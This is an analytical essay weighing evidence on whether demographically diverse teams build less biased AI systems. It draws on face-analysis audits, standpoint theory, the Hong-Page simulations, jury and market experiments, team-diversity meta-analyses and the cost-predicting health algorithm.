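Some arithmetic helps to assess the argument that anyone could have tested the dispenser on more people. Suppose a fault affects one user in ten, and five developers each try the product. If the developers resemble the users, the chance that it fails for at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the company hires from a group in which the fault affects only one person in a hundred, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. But a panel of 50 volunteers who resembled the users would reveal the fault more than 99 per cent of the time. For a known kind of fault, a proper test is far more likely to find the problem than a diverse team of five, and probably costs less.

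The reply is weaker for faults that nobody has listed yet, because someone has to think of the test first. The cognitive pathway is supposed to supply that idea. Once someone has thought of the test, a company can add it to a checklist that any engineer can follow.

The online argument about the video also casts doubt on the fourth step. Some engineers replied that this was a known problem with such devices. If the manufacturer's own engineers knew about it, the cause was not a lack of knowledge on the team but something else, such as cost or indifference.

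Stinson and Vlaad don't want to base the case for diversity on examples like this. Most AI doesn't analyze human bodies, so the link between a developer's identity and a product's faults is usually less direct. There are also too many identity groups for a small company to employ someone from each one its product affects, and no company can hire children to find out how a device works for them.

### Gender Shades

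The best-known discovery of bias in face analysis came from an outside test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80 per cent of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided these into two groups, the three lighter types and the three darker ones.

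The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each program assigned to the wrong gender in spring 2017.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the bottom row would have thought all three programs fairly good. But darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces and accounted for more than 60 per cent of each program's errors. To check whether poor photographs from the African parliaments explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were good and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8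 per cent of darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which left IBM's rate at about 17 per cent and Face++'s at about 4. Two companies that the first audit had not named did worse. Amazon's program got 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, got 22.5 per cent wrong.

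This looks like strong evidence that public embarrassment gets companies to fix their programs, though Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score to compare with, and the named companies may have tuned their programs to this sort of portrait. It is weaker evidence for diversity in hiring. Stinson and Vlaad credit women of colour with bringing faults like these to light, which supports the idea that experience helps people notice them. But the audit needed only the access that any paying customer had. Although Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when the paper appeared, the pressure on the companies came from publication and press coverage. The companies made the repairs within months, too soon for their workforces to have changed much, and they publicly explained the repairs mainly in terms of better data. Only Microsoft said much about diversity in hiring as part of the remedy.

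A 2011 study comes closer to linking developers with results. It found that face-recognition programs from Western countries worked better on white faces, and programs from East Asia worked better on East Asian faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes this to the photographs the programs were trained on. A more diverse team might collect more diverse photographs, but any team instructed to collect them might do the same.

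### Face recognition in 2026

Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The main source on recognition is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that tests programs companies submit voluntarily. Accuracy has improved greatly, and in March 2026 the best program at comparing two police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million.

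The gaps between groups have not closed. The Federation reports that the top program of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 50 when both photographs showed West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Mislabelled photographs or small samples may explain some of this, and the chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to 1.5 times. Some developers have narrowed their gaps from one version to the next while others have let them grow, so effort can reduce them. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities persisted in NIST's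 latest results.

People can notice a bias and still do little about it, as recent events in Britain show. Police there use facial recognition software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software at a lower accuracy setting, it produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects, 5.5 per cent of Black subjects and 9.9 per cent of Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Officials had known of the bias for over a year. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that police forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. Nobody had told the data-protection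 regulator about the bias, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The planned replacement appears to be better. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm has settings at which accuracy is high and does not vary significantly between groups. The department chose the product partly on its test performance and then commissioned independent tests for bias. A buyer can do both without knowing anything about the supplier's staff.

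### Why membership of a group is not enough

When a company can find a fault just by testing its product on a dark-skinned engineer's hand, it makes no difference what the engineer thinks. Most faults are harder to see, and finding them takes understanding. Standpoint theory is an account of where that understanding comes from.

The theory holds that what people know depends partly on their place in society. People who benefit from an institution have little reason to study how it treats everyone else, while those it disadvantages have to learn how it works to get by, and may notice things its managers miss. The philosopher Sandra Harding concluded that research should begin from the lives of marginalised people, because researchers who start there are less likely to take existing arrangements for granted.

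But standpoint theorists reject what another philosopher, Alison Wylie, calls "automatic epistemic privilege", the idea that belonging to an oppressed group is enough to give someone insight. One reason is that this idea implies that all women, or all Black people, think alike, the kind of stereotype that feminist and anti-racist writers set out to oppose. Another is that people can rarely explain what happened to them from their own experience alone. The rejected job applicant, for example, cannot see how other women fared.

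Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and technology, suggests that firms worried about discrimination hire graduates in Black studies, ethnic studies and gender studies. These graduates have studied how discrimination works, whatever their own background. A company that considers only demographic traits could miss them.

It is also hard to tell in advance whose experience will matter. Racism and sexism combine in ways that differ from either alone, so Black women may know things that Black men and white women don't, and may also lack knowledge that those groups have. Stinson and Vlaad mention an argument that the frequent murders of trans women in the United States are due more to hostility towards sex workers than towards trans people. If so, a trans woman recruited to advise on that violence might lack the relevant knowledge unless she had also done sex work.

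### Emergent expertise

Stinson and Vlaad use airport body scanners to show why insight and technical skill are both needed. Before a traveller enters the scanner, a staff member presses a pink button if the person looks female or a blue one if they look male. The machine compares the traveller's body with a standard female or male shape and flags anything unexpected. For many trans people, either button leads to an alert and a pat-down.

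Trans travellers discovered the pattern by telling one another about their searches. To understand its cause, they also had to know about the buttons, which security staff use all day but most passengers never notice. A well-meaning developer with no link to trans travellers or security staff would have struggled even to design the right test. So the objection that anyone could have checked is much weaker here than it was for the soap dispenser. A finer setting wouldn't solve the problem either, because the design assumes two kinds of body and many people have neither.

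Stinson and Vlaad use the term "emergent expertise" for knowledge that a group reaches by combining its members' expertise and that no member could have reached alone. They set four conditions for it. Some members must have the relevant technical skill, some must understand from experience how the system treats people, some must have a measure of both, and they must talk to one another. Members with a measure of both matter because they can translate between the other two groups. A junior engineer from a minority group might do this, or a senior white engineer who has read seriously about race.

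Their main example is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Activists, many of them gay men, learned enough virology and statistics to argue with doctors in the doctors' own terms. The standard drug trial controlled its variables strictly and gave clean answers, but it was slow, and patients were dying every day. The activists pressed for trials that would get treatments to many people quickly, and they worked with the researchers to develop a more practical kind of trial.

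The example shows that mixed teams can achieve emergent expertise, but not how often they do, because Stinson and Vlaad chose a successful case and offer no comparison with a similar group without activists. The activists also weren't the researchers' employees. They had a movement behind them and could publicly embarrass officials, which a new recruit at a technology company usually can't do. The case therefore supports consulting affected people at least as much as hiring them. Separate research on group discussion examines whether colleagues listen to one another.

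### Can diversity beat ability?

Advocates of diversity also often appeal to a mathematical result. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page reported that a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individuals. Policy documents have cited the result widely.

Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random height between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the list 3, 7, 10 looks three points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries seven, then ten, and keeps going round the list until no step leads upwards. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver's ability is the average height at which it stops, over all starting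 points.

When one solver on a team gets stuck, the next takes over from the same point, and the team stops when nobody can find a higher point. Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average height of about 92.6, and teams of ten random solvers reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places and could add little to each other's work.

The paper also includes a theorem, which relies on strong assumptions. It applies when no solver finds the top from every starting point, and when some type of solver could improve on any position below the top where a team gets stuck. Solvers must also never make things worse, and the organiser must draw them from a huge pool. Under these conditions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals.

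In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions already contain its conclusion. If there are ten equally common types of solver, a random team of 50 lacks any given type with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent, so the chance that it has all ten is roughly 95 per cent. A team with every type always finds the best solution, because the theorem assumes that some type can improve on any lesser one. The 50 best individuals in a huge pool, however, are all copies of the best type. Fifty copies do no better than one, and the theorem assumes that one sometimes fails. The proof therefore compares a team that has every method with a team that has only one, a choice few real employers face.

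Thompson also objected that the random teams in the simulation may have succeeded because of randomness, which often helps search programs, and not because of diversity. Daniel Singer (2019) responded by building teams whose lists covered as many possibilities as they could. These teams beat the random ones, so variety of method does seem to explain the teams' success in the simulation, even if the theorem proves little.

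Another difficulty is that the "best" solvers in the model are closer to lucky than expert. The heights are random, so a solver that excels on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tried smoother landscapes, in which neighbouring points have similar heights and a method that works well on one problem also works well on others. On some of these, teams of experts beat the random teams. Which team does better therefore depends on the landscape, and nobody has shown what kind of landscape best represents the task of finding bias in a hiring tool.

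Even a perfect version of the theorem would not be about gender or race, because its solvers differ only in their lists of steps. Applying it to a workforce requires the further premise that people with different identities use different methods on the task. Ten engineers of varied race and gender who took the same degree may all search in much the same way, while ten white men trained in law, nursing, statistics and sociology may search differently from one another. How closely identity is related to method is a factual question, and the answer varies by task.

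The model also assumes that all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, but people working on bias often disagree about this. If some members of a team want a bail score to have equal error rates and others want equal approval rates, taking turns improving the score may never lead them to settle on a final version.

### The same argument for political diversity

If varied backgrounds help a team catch bias, varied politics ought to help too. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes this case without siding with the left or the right. A hiring program can learn to mark down conservatives or socialists in the same way it learns to mark down women. It may copy the judgements of biased recruiters, or learn from data from a place such as Silicon Valley, where both groups are rare. CVs and social media posts contain many clues to applicants'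 politics.

Peters thinks political bias may be harder to catch than racial or gender bias because people are less ashamed of it. In one American experiment, Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most picked the student from their own party, even when the other had better grades, and party influenced their choices more than race did. A data labeler with the same attitudes may not notice any need to correct them, but a colleague with opposite political views very likely would.

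Most of Peters's examples of politically biased software are hypothetical, and Peters doesn't test whether politically mixed teams build fairer systems. Peters also concedes that such teams would be hard to assemble. People on the radical left may not want to work for companies that oppose unions and regulation, conservatives may feel out of place among mostly liberal colleagues, and political quarrels could damage cooperation.

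The argument is awkward for anyone who supports racial and gender diversity only because different people notice different things, since that reason applies to political diversity too. Standpoint theory offers a way to distinguish the two, because it ties insight to the experience of being marginalised, not to difference itself. Stinson and Vlaad take roughly this line about a memo in which a former Google engineer claimed that the company discriminated against conservative white men. They suggest that such men may be confusing marginalisation with the discomfort of being asked not to offend their colleagues. But standpoint theorists think insight has to be checked case by case, and Peters's scholarship example gives a reason to check here. A conservative who has lost out to less qualified liberals, or a socialist who has lost out to less qualified conservatives, may know something useful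 about how a hiring tool could go wrong.

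## How mixed groups share and check information

Suppose five engineers are building the tool that selects patients for extra care, and each has noticed that spending is a poor guide to illness but hasn't said so. Together they know enough to fix the problem, but they may still release the tool unchanged because each assumes the others have already thought about it or doesn't want to hold up the meeting. In the information elaboration pathway, a mix of people helps by making everyone more likely to speak up and check what others say.

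Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe how similarity among its members can keep a group from using what they know. People tend to assume that someone who looks like them also thinks like them, so they overestimate what their colleagues already know and share less of what they know themselves. They feel they ought to agree with their own group, which reacts more angrily to dissent from a member than from an outsider. They also trust information from their own group too readily, so they check less and settle on an answer too early.

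Visible difference can weaken these effects even when it has nothing to do with the task. *When surface and deep level diversity collide* gives the example of African-American and Hispanic accountants deciding which accounting rule to use. Ethnicity is irrelevant to the choice, but people still expect them to see it differently. Even if that expectation is only a stereotype, it gives people a reason to explain themselves. If the benefit depends on a false expectation, it may fade as colleagues get to know one another.

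The studies of this pathway described here measure outcomes such as the facts a jury recalls, stock prices, students' marks and company profits, but none measures algorithmic bias. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that the findings apply to AI work mainly where colleagues know, or assume they know, one another's identities.

### Mock juries

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most of the 200 participants were on jury duty at a county courthouse. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. Sommers used two Black jurors because a minority of one often gives in to the group. Everyone watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, and each jury had an hour to reach a verdict. Coders then checked recordings of the discussions against a list of 46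 facts about the case.

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related topics raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Most of the extra facts in mixed juries came from White jurors, who introduced 5.27 each there and 4.32 each in all-White juries. Black jurors introduced 4.70 each. The four White jurors therefore contributed about 3.8 of the 4.6 extra facts (4 × 0.95), and the two Black jurors about 0.8 (2 × 0.38). White jurors also made fewer errors in mixed juries, 0.73 each, compared with 1.21 in all-White ones. The cognitive pathway can't easily explain this, because the jurors whose behaviour changed most were already in the majority.

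Some of the change came before the groups discussed the case. In private votes after the video, 34 per cent of White participants in mixed groups favoured a guilty verdict, against 51 per cent of those in all-White groups. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made White jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice, though the experiment did not measure their motives. If that is the reason, the effect may be weaker on tasks that don't bring race to mind. Asking some juries about racism before the trial did not change the pattern, but the defendant was Black in every session.

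The experiment shows that mixed juries had fuller and more accurate discussions. It doesn't show whether they reached better decisions, because only one of the 29 juries convicted, which left too little variation to compare verdicts.

The Journal of Politics Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes a much larger experiment that did compare decisions. Researchers randomly assigned several thousand Americans to six-person mock juries, which had to agree on how harshly to punish a company for causing an injury. People of colour tended to favour harsher punishment. When more of them sat on a jury, its members, including White jurors, privately moved towards their view. But the verdicts were no harsher than those of all-White juries. Jurors whose views differed from the rest of their jury had trouble shifting the verdict, and this disadvantage was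 about 50 per cent larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors whose views differed by the same amount.

A team at an AI company could likewise discuss a risk more thoroughly and still release the same product, especially if someone outside the discussion makes the decision.

### Trading without talking

An experiment on stock trading comes closer to isolating misplaced trust, because the traders could not talk to each other. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 180 people to 30 markets of six traders each, some in Southeast Asia and some in North America. In 16 markets everyone came from the locally dominant ethnic group, and the other 14 included at least one trader from another ethnic group. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded for real money over ten rounds in separate cubicles. They had enough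 information to work out what the stocks were worth, and they could see every offer but not who had made it.

Prices matched the true values 58 per cent better in the diverse markets, though tests before trading had found no difference in skill between traders in the two kinds of market. Traders in the uniform markets were more likely to accept offers above the true value, and prices there crashed harder. Levine and colleagues conclude that people had too much confidence in the judgement of others from their own ethnic group, but this is an inference because the experiment recorded trades and did not measure trust. They also report that traders' errors were more alike in uniform markets, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p < 0.068).

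The finance professor Varma, in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, finds the theory plausible but the evidence unimpressive, chiefly because every ethnically uniform market consisted of traders from the dominant group. Without an all-Malay or all-Latino market, for example, nobody can tell whether the overpricing came from uniformity or from something particular to dominant groups. Joshi and Roh's review of workplaces had the same gap.

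Experiments of this type have also replicated poorly. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) retested 17 claims about experimental markets. Only 3 of the 14 originally significant results replicated, and the effects in the retests averaged 2.9 per cent of their original size. One of the failures was the finding in *Thar SHE Blows?* (Eckel and Füllbrunn, 2015) that price bubbles shrink as the share of women traders rises. The failures that Huber and colleagues single out concern emotions, self-control and gender, not ethnicity, but a striking result from 30 markets still needs a larger replication before it can count as strong evidence.

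### Better answers and less comfort

Mixed groups can do better work while thinking they are doing worse. Kellogg School of Management (2009) described an experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale in which four-person groups discussed a problem, and one member joined about five minutes after the others had started. The newcomer was either socially similar to the others or an outsider, and agreed with none, one or two of them about the answer. Groups joined by an outsider were more likely to find the right answer, though not because the outsider brought new ideas. They were also less confident in their performance and thought they had worked together less effectively. Liljenquist told BYU News that a socially distinct newcomer "leads to discomfort, but also to a better process".

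A manager who judges teams by how smoothly their meetings go could therefore favour the less accurate ones. The newcomer in the experiment only had to differ from the others in some way, not specifically in race or gender.

Discomfort probably matters more in a job than in a single laboratory session. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that members of a dominant group who feel uncomfortable may keep outsiders away or undervalue their work. They cite an analysis of three decades of American PhD dissertations, which found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce novel work but less likely to get academic jobs for it.

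*How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?* reports a field experiment in which some schools received a new employee with the same educational background as the existing staff, some received one with a different background, and a control group received nobody. Both kinds of newcomer led staff to reflect more on how they worked, so a different background was not needed to prompt reflection. It did make it harder for newcomers to gain acceptance. Staff rated those with a different background as less competent and less cooperative, although objective measures showed that they performed just as well.

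### The average effect

Laboratory experiments show that an effect can occur, but not how often it does in ordinary teams. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), Wallrich, Opara and colleagues combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, more than four times as many results as any earlier review they list. They measured the link between diversity and performance as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and decided in advance to treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as too small to matter.

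The average correlation with performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences in role or length of service. It was 0.020 for cognitive diversity, such as differences in education or personality, and 0.014 for demographic diversity. Among the demographic measures, the correlation was tiny but statistically significant for gender, and not significant for race and ethnicity.

A correlation of 0.014 is very close to zero. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team in the more diverse half has about a 50.4 per cent chance of being in the better-performing half. But results varied widely between settings. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations for demographic diversity lie between −0.178 and 0.205, which corresponds to chances of 44 to 57 per cent. Diversity may therefore noticeably help teams in some settings and hurt them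 in others.

These figures come mostly from observing existing teams. Managers may give mixed teams harder projects, which would hide a benefit, or successful employers may find it easier to recruit widely, which would exaggerate one. About 43 per cent of the results concern top management teams, and only 9 per cent of the demographic results concern race or ethnicity. Significant negative results for demographic diversity appeared in print only about a third as often as the statistical model predicted, so the true average may be even lower. But the average rises to 0.025 when the analysis uses only objective measures of performance, as would happen if mixed teams underrate themselves.

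A leading explanation for the near-zero average, the categorization-elaboration model, is that diversity has opposing effects. Differences can prompt people to explain and check things (elaboration), but they can also divide a team into "us" and "them" (categorization), and people on bad terms share less. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues tested both parts of the model in *It's about the process, not the product*, using 406 results from 38,304 teams. They found that more demographically diverse teams were more divided into social groups, but found no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration.

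This is the most direct evidence against the pathway as a description of ordinary teams, but it depends on how well the original studies measured elaboration, which there is reason to doubt. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) examined 172 studies published since the model appeared in 2004. It found that researchers widely accept the idea that social tension and information sharing affect each other, but seldom design their studies to observe it and rarely follow teams as they change. About 60 per cent of the assessments of team effectiveness came from surveys, in which respondents may report discomfort as poor performance. Better measurement could still reveal a link, but for now the support for this pathway comes mainly from laboratory studies.

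### When diversity helps more

The effect varies so much that the conditions that influence it matter more than its average size. Task complexity is the best documented of these conditions. Wallrich and colleagues found a stronger link between diversity and performance in research and development teams (0.058) than in other teams (0.020), which is mildly encouraging for AI companies. But the stronger link came from job-related diversity. Neither task complexity nor creative work strengthened the link for demographic diversity, the kind that most diversity programmes try to change.

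Equal standing should help, because people can't correct colleagues who don't have to listen to them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research in which gender diversity helped more where power was evenly shared. Wallrich and colleagues wanted to test this across all their studies, but too few had recorded who held authority within the team. They compared countries instead, and found a more positive link where people are less accepting of unequal power. This is weak support, because countries differ in many other ways.

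There is even less evidence on leadership. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that a team gains more from diversity when its leaders value inclusion, and that adding people from marginalised groups without such support may amount to "setting up these individuals for failure". Some individual studies support this. But in Wallrich and colleagues' collection, the few studies that reported whether a workplace valued diversity all described workplaces that did, so there was no comparison with workplaces that didn't.

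Studies disagree about whether diverse teams work better the longer they stay together. Sommers cites research in which tension faded as people learned to work together, but Joshi and Roh found that gender, ethnic and age diversity did more harm in long-lasting teams than in short-lived ones. Wallrich and colleagues, with far more data, found no consistent pattern. Deadlines may matter more than how long a team has been together. Sommers's mixed juries talked for about a third longer than the all-White ones, and a group that checks more will usually take longer to agree. A team with a tight deadline may therefore cut short the discussion that diversity was supposed to improve.

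The format of group work may also matter, according to *Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a classroom experiment at the London School of Economics with two cohorts of around 180 master's students on a compulsory research methods course. About 80 per cent were women, and more than half were not native speakers of English. Within seminar groups of about 16, the researchers randomly assigned students to teams of four. Each team agreed on answers to policy problems in private, then defended them in the seminar.

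In seminars with a higher share of women, students were more likely to earn top marks for their dissertations and degrees, and women who were native English speakers benefited most. In the small teams, a higher share of women made non-native speakers more likely to feel that others listened to them. Contreras and colleagues suggest that the seminars helped students build supportive networks, and that small teams gave non-native speakers more opportunity to speak.

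This experiment measured individual marks and feelings, not the quality of the teams' answers. In a class that is 80 per cent women, seminars with a higher share of women are usually less evenly mixed. A seminar with 12 women and 4 men scores 0.375 on Blau's index, while one with 14 women and 2 men scores 0.22. The results therefore suggest that having more women helped, not that a more even balance did.

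### Diversity and company profits

The best-known business argument for diversity is about whole companies, not teams. In reports published in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023, the consultancy McKinsey found that large companies with more ethnically diverse executives had higher profit margins than others in their industries. *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* (Hand and Green, 2021) quotes Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote the first three reports, as saying that leading companies pursue diversity because it is "driving real business results".

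McKinsey's method cannot show that executive diversity raises profits. John Hand told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that McKinsey measured profits over three or four years but measured the diversity of the executives only at the end. Diversity recorded in the final year can't have caused the profits of the years before it. Jeremiah Green, Hand's co-author, thinks profits led to diversity, because a profitable company has more time and money to spend on it.

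The correlation itself may not be reliable either. *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (Green and Hand, 2024) applied McKinsey's tests to the large American firms in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019. It found no statistically significant relation between the ethnic diversity of executives and profit margins, sales growth or returns to shareholders. This was not an exact replication, because McKinsey had selected its own companies from around the world, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no relation. The problem with timing is more serious, because adding more companies would not fix it.

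Wallrich and colleagues similarly found in their review that diversity in a company's top team had an average correlation of 0.011 with its financial results, which is not distinguishable from zero. Even a proven effect on profit would be weak evidence about bias, because a lender may lose hardly any money when its software misjudges a small minority of applicants.

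## Team composition and decisions about what to build

If diverse teams build fairer AI systems, the effect should be easiest to find in problem formulation, because the people who decide what a system is for have the fewest instructions to follow. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga divide this stage into choosing an overall goal, turning it into something software can predict, deciding what people may do with the prediction, and anticipating whom it will affect. Each step needs its own expertise and involves value judgements that people may disagree about.

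The team also has to decide which parts of a job to leave to people. It can turn some of the work of advising students on their courses into a prediction problem. But a good counsellor also draws out interests that students hadn't considered and supports them when they are anxious. This help may matter most to students who are the first in their family to attend university. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think that a team with experienced counsellors and student advocates is more likely to see what the software would leave out. The counsellors and advocates would have this advantage because of their work, not their gender or race.

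Later stages leave less room. An engineer whose instructions are to predict patients' medical costs usually can't decide to predict illness instead.

For a team's makeup to matter, the team needs room to choose, and people from different backgrounds have to prefer different choices and have enough influence to get their way. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call for more studies of whether diversity has these benefits in the teams that formulate problems.

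### The algorithm that predicted cost

The commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care shows how much can depend on one decision at this stage. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

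The algorithm did not use race, and it did what its makers had designed it to do. One test for bias, called calibration, checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, and each side is the average outcome Y among patients of one race with that score. When Y was the next year's medical costs, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. When Y was the number of chronic illnesses, the two sides differed widely, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. A company that checked only its cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have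 passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues then built three new algorithms in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm rated as highest risk.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
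|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding the most expensive patients, so a manager who mainly wanted to control spending had a reason to prefer predicting cost.

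The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 per cent, measured as the number of extra chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same scores. Outsiders proposed the repair, but it required a new label and a good understanding of health data rather than a new team.

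Commentators disagree about why the designers chose cost. Benjamin, in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, writes that people who design and adopt such tools "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism", but also that the tool might have worked similarly for everyone if institutions had valued Black people more. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in knowledge among data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians, which training could address. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, open with this algorithm and later claim that the shortage of women and minorities in machine learning "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Their example is face-detection software whose makers probably trained it mostly on white faces, which is a fault in the data rather than in the choice of what to predict.

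The case cannot show whether a different team would have made another choice. Obermeyer and colleagues don't report who designed the algorithm or whether anyone objected, and they had no second team to compare. They report that cost was the usual prediction target across the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had also built similar tools.

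Cost was easy to find in insurance records, and customers wanted to limit spending, so a more diverse team would have had the same reasons to choose it as a measure. All those teams may still have overlooked the same flaw because their members were alike. A designer who had struggled to get medical care might well have realised that low spending can hide serious illness, but would still have had to persuade an employer to abandon the industry's standard measure.

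Even doctors who could look at patients' records corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

### How priorities differ between groups

Surveys offer some evidence that people from different groups would make different choices. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked whether software that recommends courses to students should consider gender if this made it more accurate but steered women away from science. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (least support) to 7 (most support). Pierson also asked whether to remove racial disparities from software that predicts reoffending, even if this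 made it somewhat less accurate.

| Sample | Use gender in course recommendations: men / women | Remove racial disparities at the expense of accuracy: men / women |
|---|---|---|
| 163 people reached through social media and email lists | 2.9 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 5.0 |
| 573 people in Google's consumer survey | 3.0 / 2.5 | not asked |
| 87 computing students before a lecture | 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.4 / 5.3 |
| The same students after the lecture | 2.5 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 5.0 |

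Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in the bottom right corner. Such differences are more likely to change a team's decision when the decision is close. On course recommendations, men and women both opposed using gender on average, so an all-male team and an all-female team would probably both leave it out. On reoffending, men in the social media sample were almost exactly at the midpoint, while women clearly favoured removing the disparities, so the mix of men and women on a team could decide the outcome.

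Voting can also widen the gap between men's and women's views. In the Google sample, 41 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women answered 4 or more on course recommendations, meaning that they did not oppose using gender. In a randomly drawn team of five men from the sample, a majority would not oppose it about 33 per cent of the time. For a team of five women, the figure is about 15 per cent. Real teams seldom settle such questions by vote, and the most senior person's view may count for more than those of the other four.

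Pierson gave the hour-long lecture on fairness, with time for discussion, and afterwards more than 90 per cent of the students said that at least one view had changed. They became more willing to use gender in course recommendations, which surprised Pierson, and more willing to let algorithms replace judges' predictions. But the gap between men's and women's views did not consistently shrink. Education can therefore change what a team thinks without making its members agree. Pierson's samples had too few people from racial minorities to compare views by race.

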